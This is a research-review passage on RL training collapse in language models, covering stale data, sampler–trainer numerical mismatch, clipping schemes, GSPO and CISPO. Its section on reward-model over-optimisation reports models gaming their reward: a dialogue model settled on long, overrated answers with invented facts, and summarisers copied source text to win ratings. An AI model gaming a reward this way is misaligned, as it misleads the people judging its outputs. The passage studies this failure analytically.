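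| Task | Age of data, in updates | Synchronous accuracy, % | VCPO accuracy, % | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | up to 10 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | up to 10 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | up to 2 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 420 | 169 |

In a stress test, VCPO remained stable with data up to 128 updates old. With the truncated weights alone, the tool-use run collapsed at a lag of two. Responses in that run could reach 12,000 tokens and include up to five tool calls. The product of token ratios varies more as responses get longer, so longer responses should tolerate less lag. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

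VCPO's success fits the noise and step-size explanations equally well, because a lower learning rate both reduces the damage from a noisy update and keeps the policy closer to its data. Huang and colleagues conclude that high variance drives the collapse, which would favour the noise explanation, but the variance rises because the policy has moved away from its data. In the single run that Li and colleagues made with VCPO on their 8-billion-parameter model, it avoided collapse but reached only 42.6%, against 51.0% for ordinary importance sampling.

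Huang and colleagues' findings appear to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who attribute collapse to a persistent bias. The difference probably comes from the weights, since each study found the problem that theory predicts for its choice. Huang and colleagues weighted whole responses, which leads to high variance even with truncation at 8, while Song and colleagues used token-level ratios, which lead to bias.

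### Data a thousand updates old

Tian and colleagues trained successfully on data up to 1,023 updates old, whereas the failures above occurred at lags of 2 to 40 updates. In each of the four stages of their method, μ-GRPO, a frozen copy of the policy generates a very large set of responses, and the trainer then makes 1,024 updates, each on an unused part of that set. Ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch would copy weights to the sampler 1,024 times over the same 4,096 updates.

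With PPO's usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy levelled off early, but the model did not collapse. As the policy moved away from the sampler, more and more tokens left the clip range and stopped contributing to the gradient. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, the model improved faster at first, which showed that the old responses still contained a useful signal. It then collapsed midway through training.

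This is a direct test of limiting the policy's movement, because the data was the same age across runs and there was no critic. The looser limit led to both the faster learning and the collapse. For tokens with a negative advantage, the lower bound is the one that matters. At 0.8, clipping prevents updates from lowering a token's probability further once it has fallen by a fifth, whereas at 0 it never prevents them.

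Tian and colleagues then looked for the harmful updates. In the collapsing runs, tokens with a negative advantage became far less likely under the current policy than under the sampler, as expected from the feedback loop. They called such a token a trigger when its probability ratio fell below a threshold such as 0.0001. They removed different parts of the responses that contained triggers and trained again.

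Removing only the triggers did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first trigger did. Suppose the fiftieth token of a failed response has become 20,000 times less likely. The current policy would almost never reach the fifty-first token of that text, but if that token's own ratio is 0.9, token-level GRPO still gives it nearly a full-strength update. This happens because the clip is applied to each token separately and ignores how unlikely the whole text has become. The policy remained stable under the loose limit once it was no longer trained on text it had become very unlikely to produce, so this experiment identifies the cause more narrowly than the clip experiment.

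μ-GRPO keeps the loose clip and by default drops any failed response that contains a trigger. It matched or exceeded the average accuracy of ordinary GRPO on four of five models and made training about 1.5 times as fast on average. The largest gain in speed that Tian and colleagues highlight is 2.2 times, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) proposes M2PO, another method for very stale data. M2PO leaves out tokens until a measure of the spread of the importance weights falls below a threshold, so it limits the whole batch, whereas PPO's clip limits each token. Li and colleagues got poor results with it. With a frozen sampler, their 8-billion-parameter model ended at 0% accuracy. In a milder test, in which the sampler received new weights after every step and the data were at most four versions old, their 1.7-billion-parameter model ended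 at 23.8%, below its initial accuracy. These were single runs by researchers with a competing method, so they are weak evidence against M2PO, but they suggest that its success depends on the training settings.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Age of data, in updates | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1.7B | up to 4 | none | collapse |
| Li and colleagues, 1.7B | up to 4 | importance sampling | 52.9%, against 56.8% with fresh data |
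| Huang and colleagues, tool use | up to 2 | truncated response weights | collapse |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | up to 10 | truncated response weights | collapse |
| Huang and colleagues, stress test | up to 128 | VCPO | stable |
| Song and colleagues | up to 31 | usual clip | collapse unless the learning rate is low |
| Tian and colleagues | up to 1,023 | usual clip | stable, early plateau |
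| Tian and colleagues | up to 1,023 | loose clip | early gains, then collapse |
| Tian and colleagues | up to 1,023 | loose clip, failed responses with triggers dropped | stable |

The age of the data alone does not predict whether training fails. Training with an uncorrected gradient failed on data four updates old or less, while protected runs remained stable on data more than 100 or even 1,000 updates old. The successful methods either keep the policy close to its data, as VCPO does by lowering the learning rate, or discard updates for which the data are no longer informative, as μ-GRPO does by dropping responses.

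The learning rate also makes staleness hard to compare between studies. Under Song and colleagues' rule, 1,000 updates at one learning rate correspond to 10 updates at a rate 100 times as high. Li and colleagues used plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.01, while Song and colleagues used a version of Adam at rates of $10^{-6}$ and below. The two optimisers scale their steps differently, so these rates are not directly comparable, and one study's updates may each move the policy much further than the other's.

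Experiments disagree about clipping partly because they put different policies in the denominator of the ratio. PPO with a clip kept working with a sampler up to 64 steps behind in Marek and Ryabinin's experiment, but fell to 0% on the smallest model in Li and colleagues' runs. The failed runs calculated the ratio relative to the trainer's policy just before each batch, which left out all movement since the sampler's last weight copy. A policy could move 10% per batch for 40 batches without triggering the clip. Tian and colleagues calculated the ratio relative to the sampler's weights, which includes the accumulated movement.

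That does not explain every case. Song and colleagues also define the ratio relative to the policy that generated the data, yet their runs collapsed with data at most 31 updates old, and at the higher learning rates with data at most 7 updates old. If their program followed the definition, clipping alone was not enough to prevent collapse. A higher learning rate or a different model could explain the contrast with Tian and colleagues' tightly clipped run. Testing this would require running both training schedules on the same model and measuring how far the policy moves from the sampler in each.

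## Language-model experiments on numerical mismatch

A sampler with up-to-date weights can still produce off-policy data, because the sampling and training software often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This numerical mismatch is tiny for most tokens, but since 2025 several groups have blamed it for training collapses in runs with fresh data. The algorithms used in those runs, mainly REINFORCE and GRPO, have no critic, so critic error cannot be the cause.

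### Different probabilities from the same weights

The sampler generates a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the tokens in parallel. They use different kernels (the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor), which add the same numbers in different orders. The order matters because computers round their results. In BF16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding 0.003 three times, rounding after each addition, gives 1. Adding the three small numbers together first gives about 1.0078. Real kernels usually keep their running sums in a more precise format, so their errors are smaller, but the errors pass through dozens of layers.

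Mixture-of-experts models can turn a small error into a large one. Their router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300 in the sampler, a rounding error can reverse their order in the trainer, and the token then passes through different weights.

Rounding the weights to BF16 when copying them can add further error. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them must move by about 0.00006 before its rounded copy changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes Adam about 60 steps in the same direction. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) treats this loss of small updates as a hidden form of mismatch.

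A small difference in probability matters most for rare tokens. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.003, the difference is 0.002 but the ratio is 3. The same difference between 0.500 and 0.502 gives a ratio of 1.004. The log-probabilities of rare tokens are also more sensitive to logit errors. Raising the logit of a token with probability $p$ by 0.1 raises its log-probability by about $0.1\,(1-p)$, which is 0.001 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.1 at $p = 0.01$. The gradient on a sampled token's own logit also scales with $1-p$, so the tokens with the least reliable probabilities cause some of the largest updates.

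These errors do not simply average out, because the batch contains too many of the tokens whose probability the sampler overestimates. If the trainer gives each of two rare tokens a probability of 0.002, while the sampler gives one 0.003 and the other 0.001, the first appears three times as often as the second.

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), Zhong, Ling and colleagues took a sentence that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written about an AIME problem and recalculated its token probabilities in the trainer. Most tokens had nearly the same probability in the sampler and the trainer. After "The problem states", however, the sampler's most likely token was "that", while the trainer gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line.

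### Truncated importance sampling

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in a post titled *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They loaded the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into vLLM, a common sampler, and FSDP, a common trainer. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. They first suspected vLLM and patched it to report the probabilities it had actually sampled from. They then turned to a correction, truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by

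$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)},\; C\right),$$

where $q$ is the sampler's probability, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability with the same weights, and $C$ is an upper limit. At $C = 2$, the rare token with a ratio of 3 counts double. Without a limit, a token with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.01 would count a thousand times. The limit leaves some bias in exchange for less noise. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, their workshop paper, reports that the correction keeps training stable even with a heavily quantised sampler, one that stores numbers in a very coarse format.

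In GRPO, this weight is separate from PPO's clipped ratio, which compares the trainer's new probability with its own old one. Merging the two into a single clipped ratio works badly. If the mismatch alone gives a good token a ratio of 1.3, PPO's upper bound of 1.2 blocks the update before the policy has moved. Liang, Tang and colleagues tried the merged ratio in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) and found that it clipped many more tokens and that the model stopped improving.

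Liu, Li and colleagues argued in *When Speed Kills Stability* (September 2025) that correcting each token separately is not enough, because token weights don't account for how likely the trainer was to reach that point in the text. They used one ratio for the whole response and discarded responses whose ratio exceeded a limit. Qi, Liu and colleagues reported in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) that this method was more stable but learned slowly, because whole-response ratios vary so much. If token ratios typically vary by 2%, the earlier formula gives an effective sample size of 67% of the batch for 1,000-token responses but only 2% for 10,000-token ones.

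A later comparison favoured token weights. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per fresh batch. Without a correction, the run collapsed at around step 300. Most corrections only delayed the collapse, and performance then fell further than in the uncorrected run. Only truncated importance sampling of single tokens prevented the collapse, which shows that a less biased correction is not always more stable.

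### Switching from BF16 to FP16

Qi and colleagues tried to remove the rounding errors at their source by replacing BF16 with the older FP16 format. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the size of a number and 7 for its precision. FP16 uses 5 and 10, so its numbers are eight times as finely spaced. In the example of adding 0.003 to 1 three times, both orders give 1.0088 in FP16. But FP16 has a narrower range, so small gradients can round to zero. Programs avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

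To measure the mismatch without training, Qi and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sample 32 answers to each problem from two mathematics competitions, then recalculated the answers' probabilities in the trainer. The sampling and training programs agreed much more closely in FP16 than in BF16. The model's accuracy hardly depended on the format. On AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit, it was 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in the 32-bit format FP32. Any benefit of finer precision in training must therefore come from something other than a direct improvement in the model's accuracy.

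In their training runs, FP16 was more stable than BF16 with five algorithms, including a plain policy gradient. It was also more stable for several model families, a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, and in two software frameworks. Results across this range of settings support rounding as a cause of instability. But switching from BF16 to FP16 also makes the trainer's own gradients more precise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the disagreement between the two programs.

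### A sampler with zero mismatch

Zhong and colleagues isolated numerical mismatch by building VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order. The fixed order matters because even a single kernel can give different results when the batch size changes. They trained models with either VeXact or vLLM as the sampler and compared the rewards.

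| Model and algorithm | Reward with vLLM | Reward with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B mixture of experts, REINFORCE | fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280 | rose to 0.75 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B, GRPO, trainer's old probabilities | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, and to nearly 0 after step 1,665 | about 0.93 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B, GRPO, sampler's old probabilities | fell to about 0.4 | about 0.93 |

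The REINFORCE result bears directly on the claim that plain policy gradients fail because their updates are too large. REINFORCE took one step per fresh batch with no limit on the step, and it kept improving when the probabilities were exact. On AIME problems, the same model's score rose to 0.53 with VeXact but fell from 0.29 to 0.07 with vLLM. The steps were therefore not too large for accurate data, and the mismatch was enough to make an otherwise successful run collapse. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE was also much more stable with VeXact.

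The GRPO runs made four updates per batch, so they needed the old policy's probabilities to compute the clipped ratio. A program can recompute these in the trainer or take them from the sampler. Recomputing them treats the data as if the trainer had generated it. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell, partly recovered and then collapsed. For the first 700 steps, two standard estimates of the KL divergence between the trainer's old and new policies stayed close to those of the VeXact run, although the reward was already falling. This suggests that unusually large policy updates did not cause the early decline. However, the estimates are averages and could miss large changes in the probabilities of a few tokens.

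Taking the old probabilities from the sampler corrects the ratio but did not prevent the decline. Zhong and colleagues think the gradient improves the trainer's version of the policy in ways that don't carry over to the sampler's version. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one token can push another's probability in the wrong direction. The test also took place long before any collapse, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

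GRPO runs with two more random seeds, another dataset and a Llama 3.2 model gave the same overall result. All the tasks were in mathematics.

### Repairs to the GRPO update

The VeXact run also provided a standard for judging corrections. Truncated importance sampling corrects the weight of each token. For the token in the previous section whose true ratio was 1.5, recomputing gives only 1.43, and multiplying by the weight of 1.05 makes up the difference. The correction does not change how often each text appears in the data.

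Rejecting whole responses removes those in which many small differences have added up. Zhong and colleagues found that choosing which responses to reject by the numerical mismatch alone gave higher rewards than using the full ratio between the current policy and the sampler. The full ratio also includes how far the policy has moved since the batch began, so it can reject a response merely because the policy has learned from it.

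Together, the token weights and the rejection rule based on numerical mismatch produced a reward curve close to VeXact's. Corrections can therefore prevent most of the harm from mismatch even when training and generation use different software. However, the rejection rule discards responses that may contain useful information, and the thresholds are hard to set without a zero-mismatch run for comparison. The corrections also require the trainer to recompute the probabilities, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

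### A fixed error or a growing one

If mismatch comes only from rounding, the learning rate should not affect it. Zhang and colleagues found that it did. They measured the mismatch between the trainer's policy $\pi$ and the sampler's policy $\mu$ over whole responses:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\log \pi(y_i) - \log \mu(y_i)\big|,$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the responses in a batch. In the run that collapsed at around step 300, $D$ began to rise at about the same time, and the gradient had become larger too. With a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the mismatch stayed low. They suggest that large updates lead the weights into regions where the model is more sensitive to rounding errors.

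This result seems to conflict with the roughly constant numerical discrepancy that Li and colleagues found, but the two groups measured different things. Liang and colleagues used a third measure.

| Study | Measure | Sampler format | Maximum response, tokens | Training observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | sum over a response | BF16 | 8,192 | through a collapse | rose sharply |
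| Li and colleagues | average per token | FP8 | 377 | 40 steps without collapse | about 0.02 throughout |
| Liang and colleagues | KL estimate per token | FP8 | 8,192 | hundreds of steps | rose |

FP8 is an 8-bit format that makes sampling faster and increases the mismatch.

Because $D$ is a sum over the response, it grows with response length even if the error per token is constant. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, which could have raised $D$ up to fourfold. But the sharp rise in $D$ came 200 steps later, so length cannot fully explain it. Old weights cannot explain it either, since each batch was fresh and used only once. The mismatch per token therefore probably grew. Liang and colleagues' results support this, because their measure does not depend directly on length.

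Li and colleagues chose short runs so that the policy would not collapse during measurement. Their finding holds for early, healthy training and does not rule out later growth in the mismatch. Most likely, the mismatch starts as a nearly fixed rounding error and grows once the policy has changed a great deal. It is less clear whether that growth causes the collapse, because the two began together in Zhang and colleagues' run and the growth could instead be a symptom.

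Even a constant mismatch harms training. With an FP8 sampler and no correction, Li and colleagues' smallest model reached 26.4% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 46.5% with a BF16 sampler. Truncated importance sampling raised the FP8 accuracy to 43.2%, and score centering raised it to 46.5%. On long responses, the differences in log-probability added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,000 in the probability of the whole text, yet the bias left in the corrected gradients was no larger than the noise. A large value of a measure like $D$ therefore does not prove that the updates are harmful.

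### Lowering the learning rate

A constant learning rate of $10^{-7}$ makes training slow, so Zhang and colleagues start at $10^{-6}$ and halve the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They base the interval on when response length suddenly grows, which they regard as an early warning. This growth came at about step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the growth came at about step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. Based on only these two models, they recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the growth occurs.

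Their theoretical argument helps to separate the effects of noise and bias. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $b$ the bias of its estimate, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $L$ a limit on the curvature of the expected return $J$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the return, on average, by at least

$$\eta\left(1-\tfrac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|g\|^2 \;+\; \eta(1-L\eta)\, g^{\top} b \;-\; \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(\|b\|^2 + \sigma^2\right).$$

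For small $\eta$, cutting the learning rate tenfold shrinks the first two terms about tenfold and the last one about a hundredfold. Smaller steps therefore help when noise and curvature are the problem. If the bias is so strong that the average update points downhill, smaller steps only slow the decline. A schedule that prevents collapse, rather than delaying it, would imply that the average update still pointed uphill and that the steps were too long given their error.

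The run at a constant low learning rate is only weak evidence that this rate prevents the collapse rather than delaying it. After 1,500 steps at $10^{-7}$, its learning rates add up to only half the original run's total at step 300. The learning-rate schedule is a better test. With an interval of 204, its total passes the original run's step-300 total at about step 400, so a smaller total cannot be the only reason for stability after that point.

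Zhang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model in FP16. It collapsed much as it had in BF16, and the schedule stabilised it too. This conflicts with Qi and colleagues' conclusion that FP16 removes the problem. If the mismatch stayed low in the FP16 run until performance fell, something other than rounding caused the collapse. If the mismatch rose beforehand, FP16 had only reduced it.

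### Testing the deployed policy

Users receive responses from a sampler, not from the trainer. Qi and colleagues had already noted that weights tuned for the trainer's probabilities need not be the best ones for the sampler. Liang and colleagues developed this objection into a training method. They write the sampler's policy before and after update $k$ as $\mu_k$ and $\mu_{k+1}$, and the trainer's as $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{k+1}$. Let $G_k = J(\mu_k) - J(\pi_k)$ be the gap in expected reward between the two programs before the update, and $G_{k+1}$ the gap after it. The deployed policy then improves by the trainer's gain plus the change in the gap:

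$$\big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\big] + \big[G_{k+1} - G_k\big].$$

If an update raises the trainer's expected reward from 0.50 to 0.53 but lowers the sampler's from 0.50 to 0.48, the trainer gains 0.03, but the gap after the update (sampler minus trainer) is −0.05 and the deployed policy is worse.

Their method, monotonic inference policy update, first calculates a candidate update with truncated importance sampling. It then copies the new weights to the sampler, which writes a group of responses to each of several validation problems. For each response, the program computes the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ and the ratio $\rho_i$ of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, averaged geometrically over the tokens. The test score is

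$$\hat{T} = -\,\mathrm{mean}\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i\big).$$

Suppose two correct responses have advantages of +1 and two wrong ones have advantages of −1. If the trainer's ratios are 1.02 for the correct responses and 0.98 for the wrong ones, the score is −0.02. The trainer assigns more probability to the correct responses than the sampler does, so part of its gain has probably not reached the deployed policy. If the score falls below zero by more than a small tolerance, the program rejects the candidate and restores the previous weights and optimiser state. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the tolerance started at 0.001 and shrank to zero over the first 100 steps.

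The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with an FP8 sampler.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, % | Qwen3 1.7B, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GRPO without tokens of large mismatch | 63.4 | 51.7 |
| GRPO with a decaying learning rate | 65.7 | 52.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling only | 65.4 | – |
| Acceptance test only | 62.8 | – |
| Truncated importance sampling and acceptance test | 66.7 | 54.0 |

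The full method was stable on both models, while the first three methods in the table got worse later in training. Used alone, the acceptance test prevented collapse but lowered accuracy on the larger model, because it cannot improve a poor candidate.

Rejecting updates also slows changes to the policy, so Liang and colleagues compared the acceptance test with random rejection, both without importance sampling. Training still collapsed when 67.0% of updates were rejected at random, but not when the test rejected 53.5%. Which updates were rejected therefore mattered more than how many. This is evidence that the mismatch identifies harmful updates, although random rejection did not shorten the accepted steps.

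The test is weaker than the method's name suggests, because it compares the trainer and the sampler at the same new weights and never compares the new sampler with the old one. An update that damaged the trainer and the sampler equally would pass. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee improvement. A stricter threshold is not necessarily safer. With one such threshold, the program persistently rejected updates after about step 280, and accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

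### Mismatch and step size

Zhong and colleagues prevented collapse by removing the mismatch without shortening the steps, while Zhang and colleagues used shorter steps with the same software. Both results make sense if collapse depends on data error and step size together. The same update can be safe when the probabilities are exact but too large when they are slightly wrong. Similarly, the plateau in Beukman and colleagues' example occurred only with both noise and a large step.

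On this account, the mismatch is a cause of collapse, not just a sign that steps are too large. The best evidence is the REINFORCE runs, because the same algorithm succeeded when its data had no mismatch. Step size determines how much mismatch a run can withstand, but whether reducing it prevents collapse seems to depend on the sampler. A decaying learning rate was enough with BF16 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but not with the larger errors of FP8 in Liang and colleagues' experiments, although Liang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method.

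Training with VeXact at a range of learning rates would show when steps become too large even without numerical mismatch. Comparing that limit with the limit for an ordinary sampler would measure how much the mismatch narrows the range of safe learning rates. If the two limits were close, most collapses would be due to steps that were already almost too large. The mixture-of-experts run suggests that the limits are far apart for that kind of model, since its reward kept rising with VeXact long after the run with the ordinary sampler had begun to fail.

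## Collapses reported from language-model training runs

Developers have also described failures in the runs that produce their released models. These accounts show what happens at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that the model's full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 graphics processors, which would cost about $535,000 to rent. At that price, few developers repeat a failed run to see whether it fails again, and they often change several things at once to rescue it. They also choose which runs to describe, and a company with a new training method has more reason to publish a collapse that the method fixed than runs in which the old method worked.

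### The KL penalty in preference training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. A preference model scored the responses. To keep the policy close to the model it started from, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

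Here $r(x,y)$ is the preference model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\rho$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model.

The penalty partly guarded against errors in the preference model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy's texts grow less similar to the preference model's training data. In the style tasks, people judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, policies that moved further from the starting model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

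Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes had very different KL divergences. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, by up to 2% at a time, to keep the divergence near a target.

Such a penalty does not limit the size of an update. It depends only on the total divergence, so it would be the same whether the policy covered the distance in one huge update or many small ones. For small movements, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 100 equal updates in the same direction with a divergence of 0.00001 each add up to about 0.1. That total is ten times TRPO's cap of 0.01, although each update is far below the cap. The penalty also acts late. It can pull a policy back after an oversized update, but only by lowering the reward for responses that the policy has already become more likely to write.

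### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model with ordinary PPO. The training loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. The responses had become longer and their perplexity had fallen, meaning the model was more certain of each next token. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse". The policy had settled on a few patterns that the preference model overrated. On test data, the preference model had sometimes scored long answers with invented facts much higher than the answers people preferred.

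This over-optimisation can look like update instability because both can end in repetitive or meaningless text, but the cause is different. PPO was raising the reward it was given, whereas an unstable update lowers it. A more accurate gradient would have raised the reward faster, and smaller steps would probably have only delayed the problem. To tell the two failures apart, a developer needs a measure of quality independent of the training reward. If quality falls while the reward rises, the problem is the reward, but if both fall, over-optimisation cannot be the whole explanation.

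In a training run by Ziegler and colleagues, a programming error reversed the sign of both the preference score and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. The penalty still kept the text fluent, but the policy was now trained to get the lowest possible ratings, and it learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The run showed no sign of instability because the updates worked well, though on the wrong objective.

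Even direct human judgements can mislead. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on another. Hired evaluators preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some evaluators checked mainly for copying because it was quick.

In the Chinese dialogue model, normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range stabilised training for a while, but perplexity, length and KL divergence still showed steady trends that pointed to a later collapse. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 kept training stable for longer. Anthropic had earlier found that a KL penalty made little difference, but its weight was only 0.001. Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, PPO-max, remained stable for 10,000 steps. It combined the KL penalty with reward clipping, critic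 pretraining, gradient clipping and several other changes, so this result alone does not show which of them were necessary.

### Expert routing and GSPO

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team describe training collapses under GRPO that were often irreversible. Returning to an earlier checkpoint did not help, even when the team also adjusted the clip range, allowed longer responses or changed the questions.

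The failed restarts suggest a lasting cause, either in the training method or in damage already present in the checkpoint. If one unlucky batch had caused the collapse, restarting from an earlier checkpoint should often have avoided it, because the new run would have drawn different samples. The strength of this evidence depends on how many restarts the team tried and how far back they went, and the paper reports neither number.

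Zheng and colleagues found a likely cause of instability in mixture-of-experts models. When they passed the same responses through a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after a gradient update, about 10% of the activated experts changed. Like rounding errors, even a small update could therefore make a token's probability jump, which made the token ratios erratic.

The first remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use the same ones when the trainer computes the ratios. GRPO needed Routing Replay to train this model properly. Runs with and without it differed only in routing, so this comparison is the best evidence in the paper that changes in which experts are used contribute to the failure. However, Routing Replay needs extra memory and communication, and it may limit what the model can learn.

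Their second remedy was a new algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio for token $t$ of that response, so $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts $s_i$ into PPO's clipped objective. When the clip takes effect, the entire response stops contributing to the gradient.

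The clip range was 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for the GRPO baseline. It has to be narrow because $s_i$ is an average. This range allows the probability of a whole 1,000-token response to fall to 74% of its old value or rise to 149%. The probability of a 10,000-token response can fall to 5% or rise to 55 times its old value.

GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more efficiently. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The two clip ranges suggest another explanation, that GSPO may be more stable because it stops updates much earlier. If the logarithms of the token ratios were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.01, a token would have to move more than 20 standard deviations to leave GRPO's range, but about 29% of 1,000-token responses would fall outside GSPO's.

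The paper's explanation is that a ratio based on one sampled token cannot correct for old data and only adds noise. This is doubtful as a general argument, because the update averages over all the tokens in a batch, and REINFORCE also learns from one sampled action per state. The argument is more convincing for mixture-of-experts models, where changes in which experts are used add noise to the ratios themselves.

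*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested part of this explanation on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. It compared a version close to GSPO with one that kept the clip but did not multiply the gradient by $s_i$. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clip matters more than the weighting. With a clip range as narrow as the Qwen team's, most of the unclipped weights would be almost exactly 1 anyway. But neither version used token ratios, so the test does not show whether GSPO's advantage comes from its tighter limit or from removing noisy token weights. An experiment that combined token weights with GSPO's clip could separate these two effects.

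GSPO has drawbacks too. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio obscures differences between tokens and that cautious clip ranges can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. Other developers have nevertheless adopted it. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), for example, used GSPO to train models for peer review and cited the risk of collapse in mixture-of-experts models. Such adoption shows that the explanation is influential but does not test it. GRPO does not always fail on mixture-of-experts models, since DeepSeek used it for V3, which is one.

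### Clipping and precision in MiniMax-M1

MiniMax blamed GRPO's clip for holding back learning in early experiments for MiniMax-M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters. GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning, which the researchers traced to the clipping of words such as "However" and "Wait". These words often begin a reconsideration but had low probabilities in the base model. MiniMax made 16 updates on each batch. After the first, the probability ratios for these words were often above the clip range, so the words contributed nothing to the later updates.

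Its alternative, CISPO, limits the weight on each token but never removes the token from the gradient:

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If a good token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 and the upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, PPO gives the token zero gradient, while CISPO keeps raising its probability with a weight of 1.2. If a bad token's probability has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01, PPO again gives it zero gradient, while CISPO keeps lowering its probability with a weight of 0.5. The smaller weight corrects for the token appearing more often in the old data than it would under the current policy.

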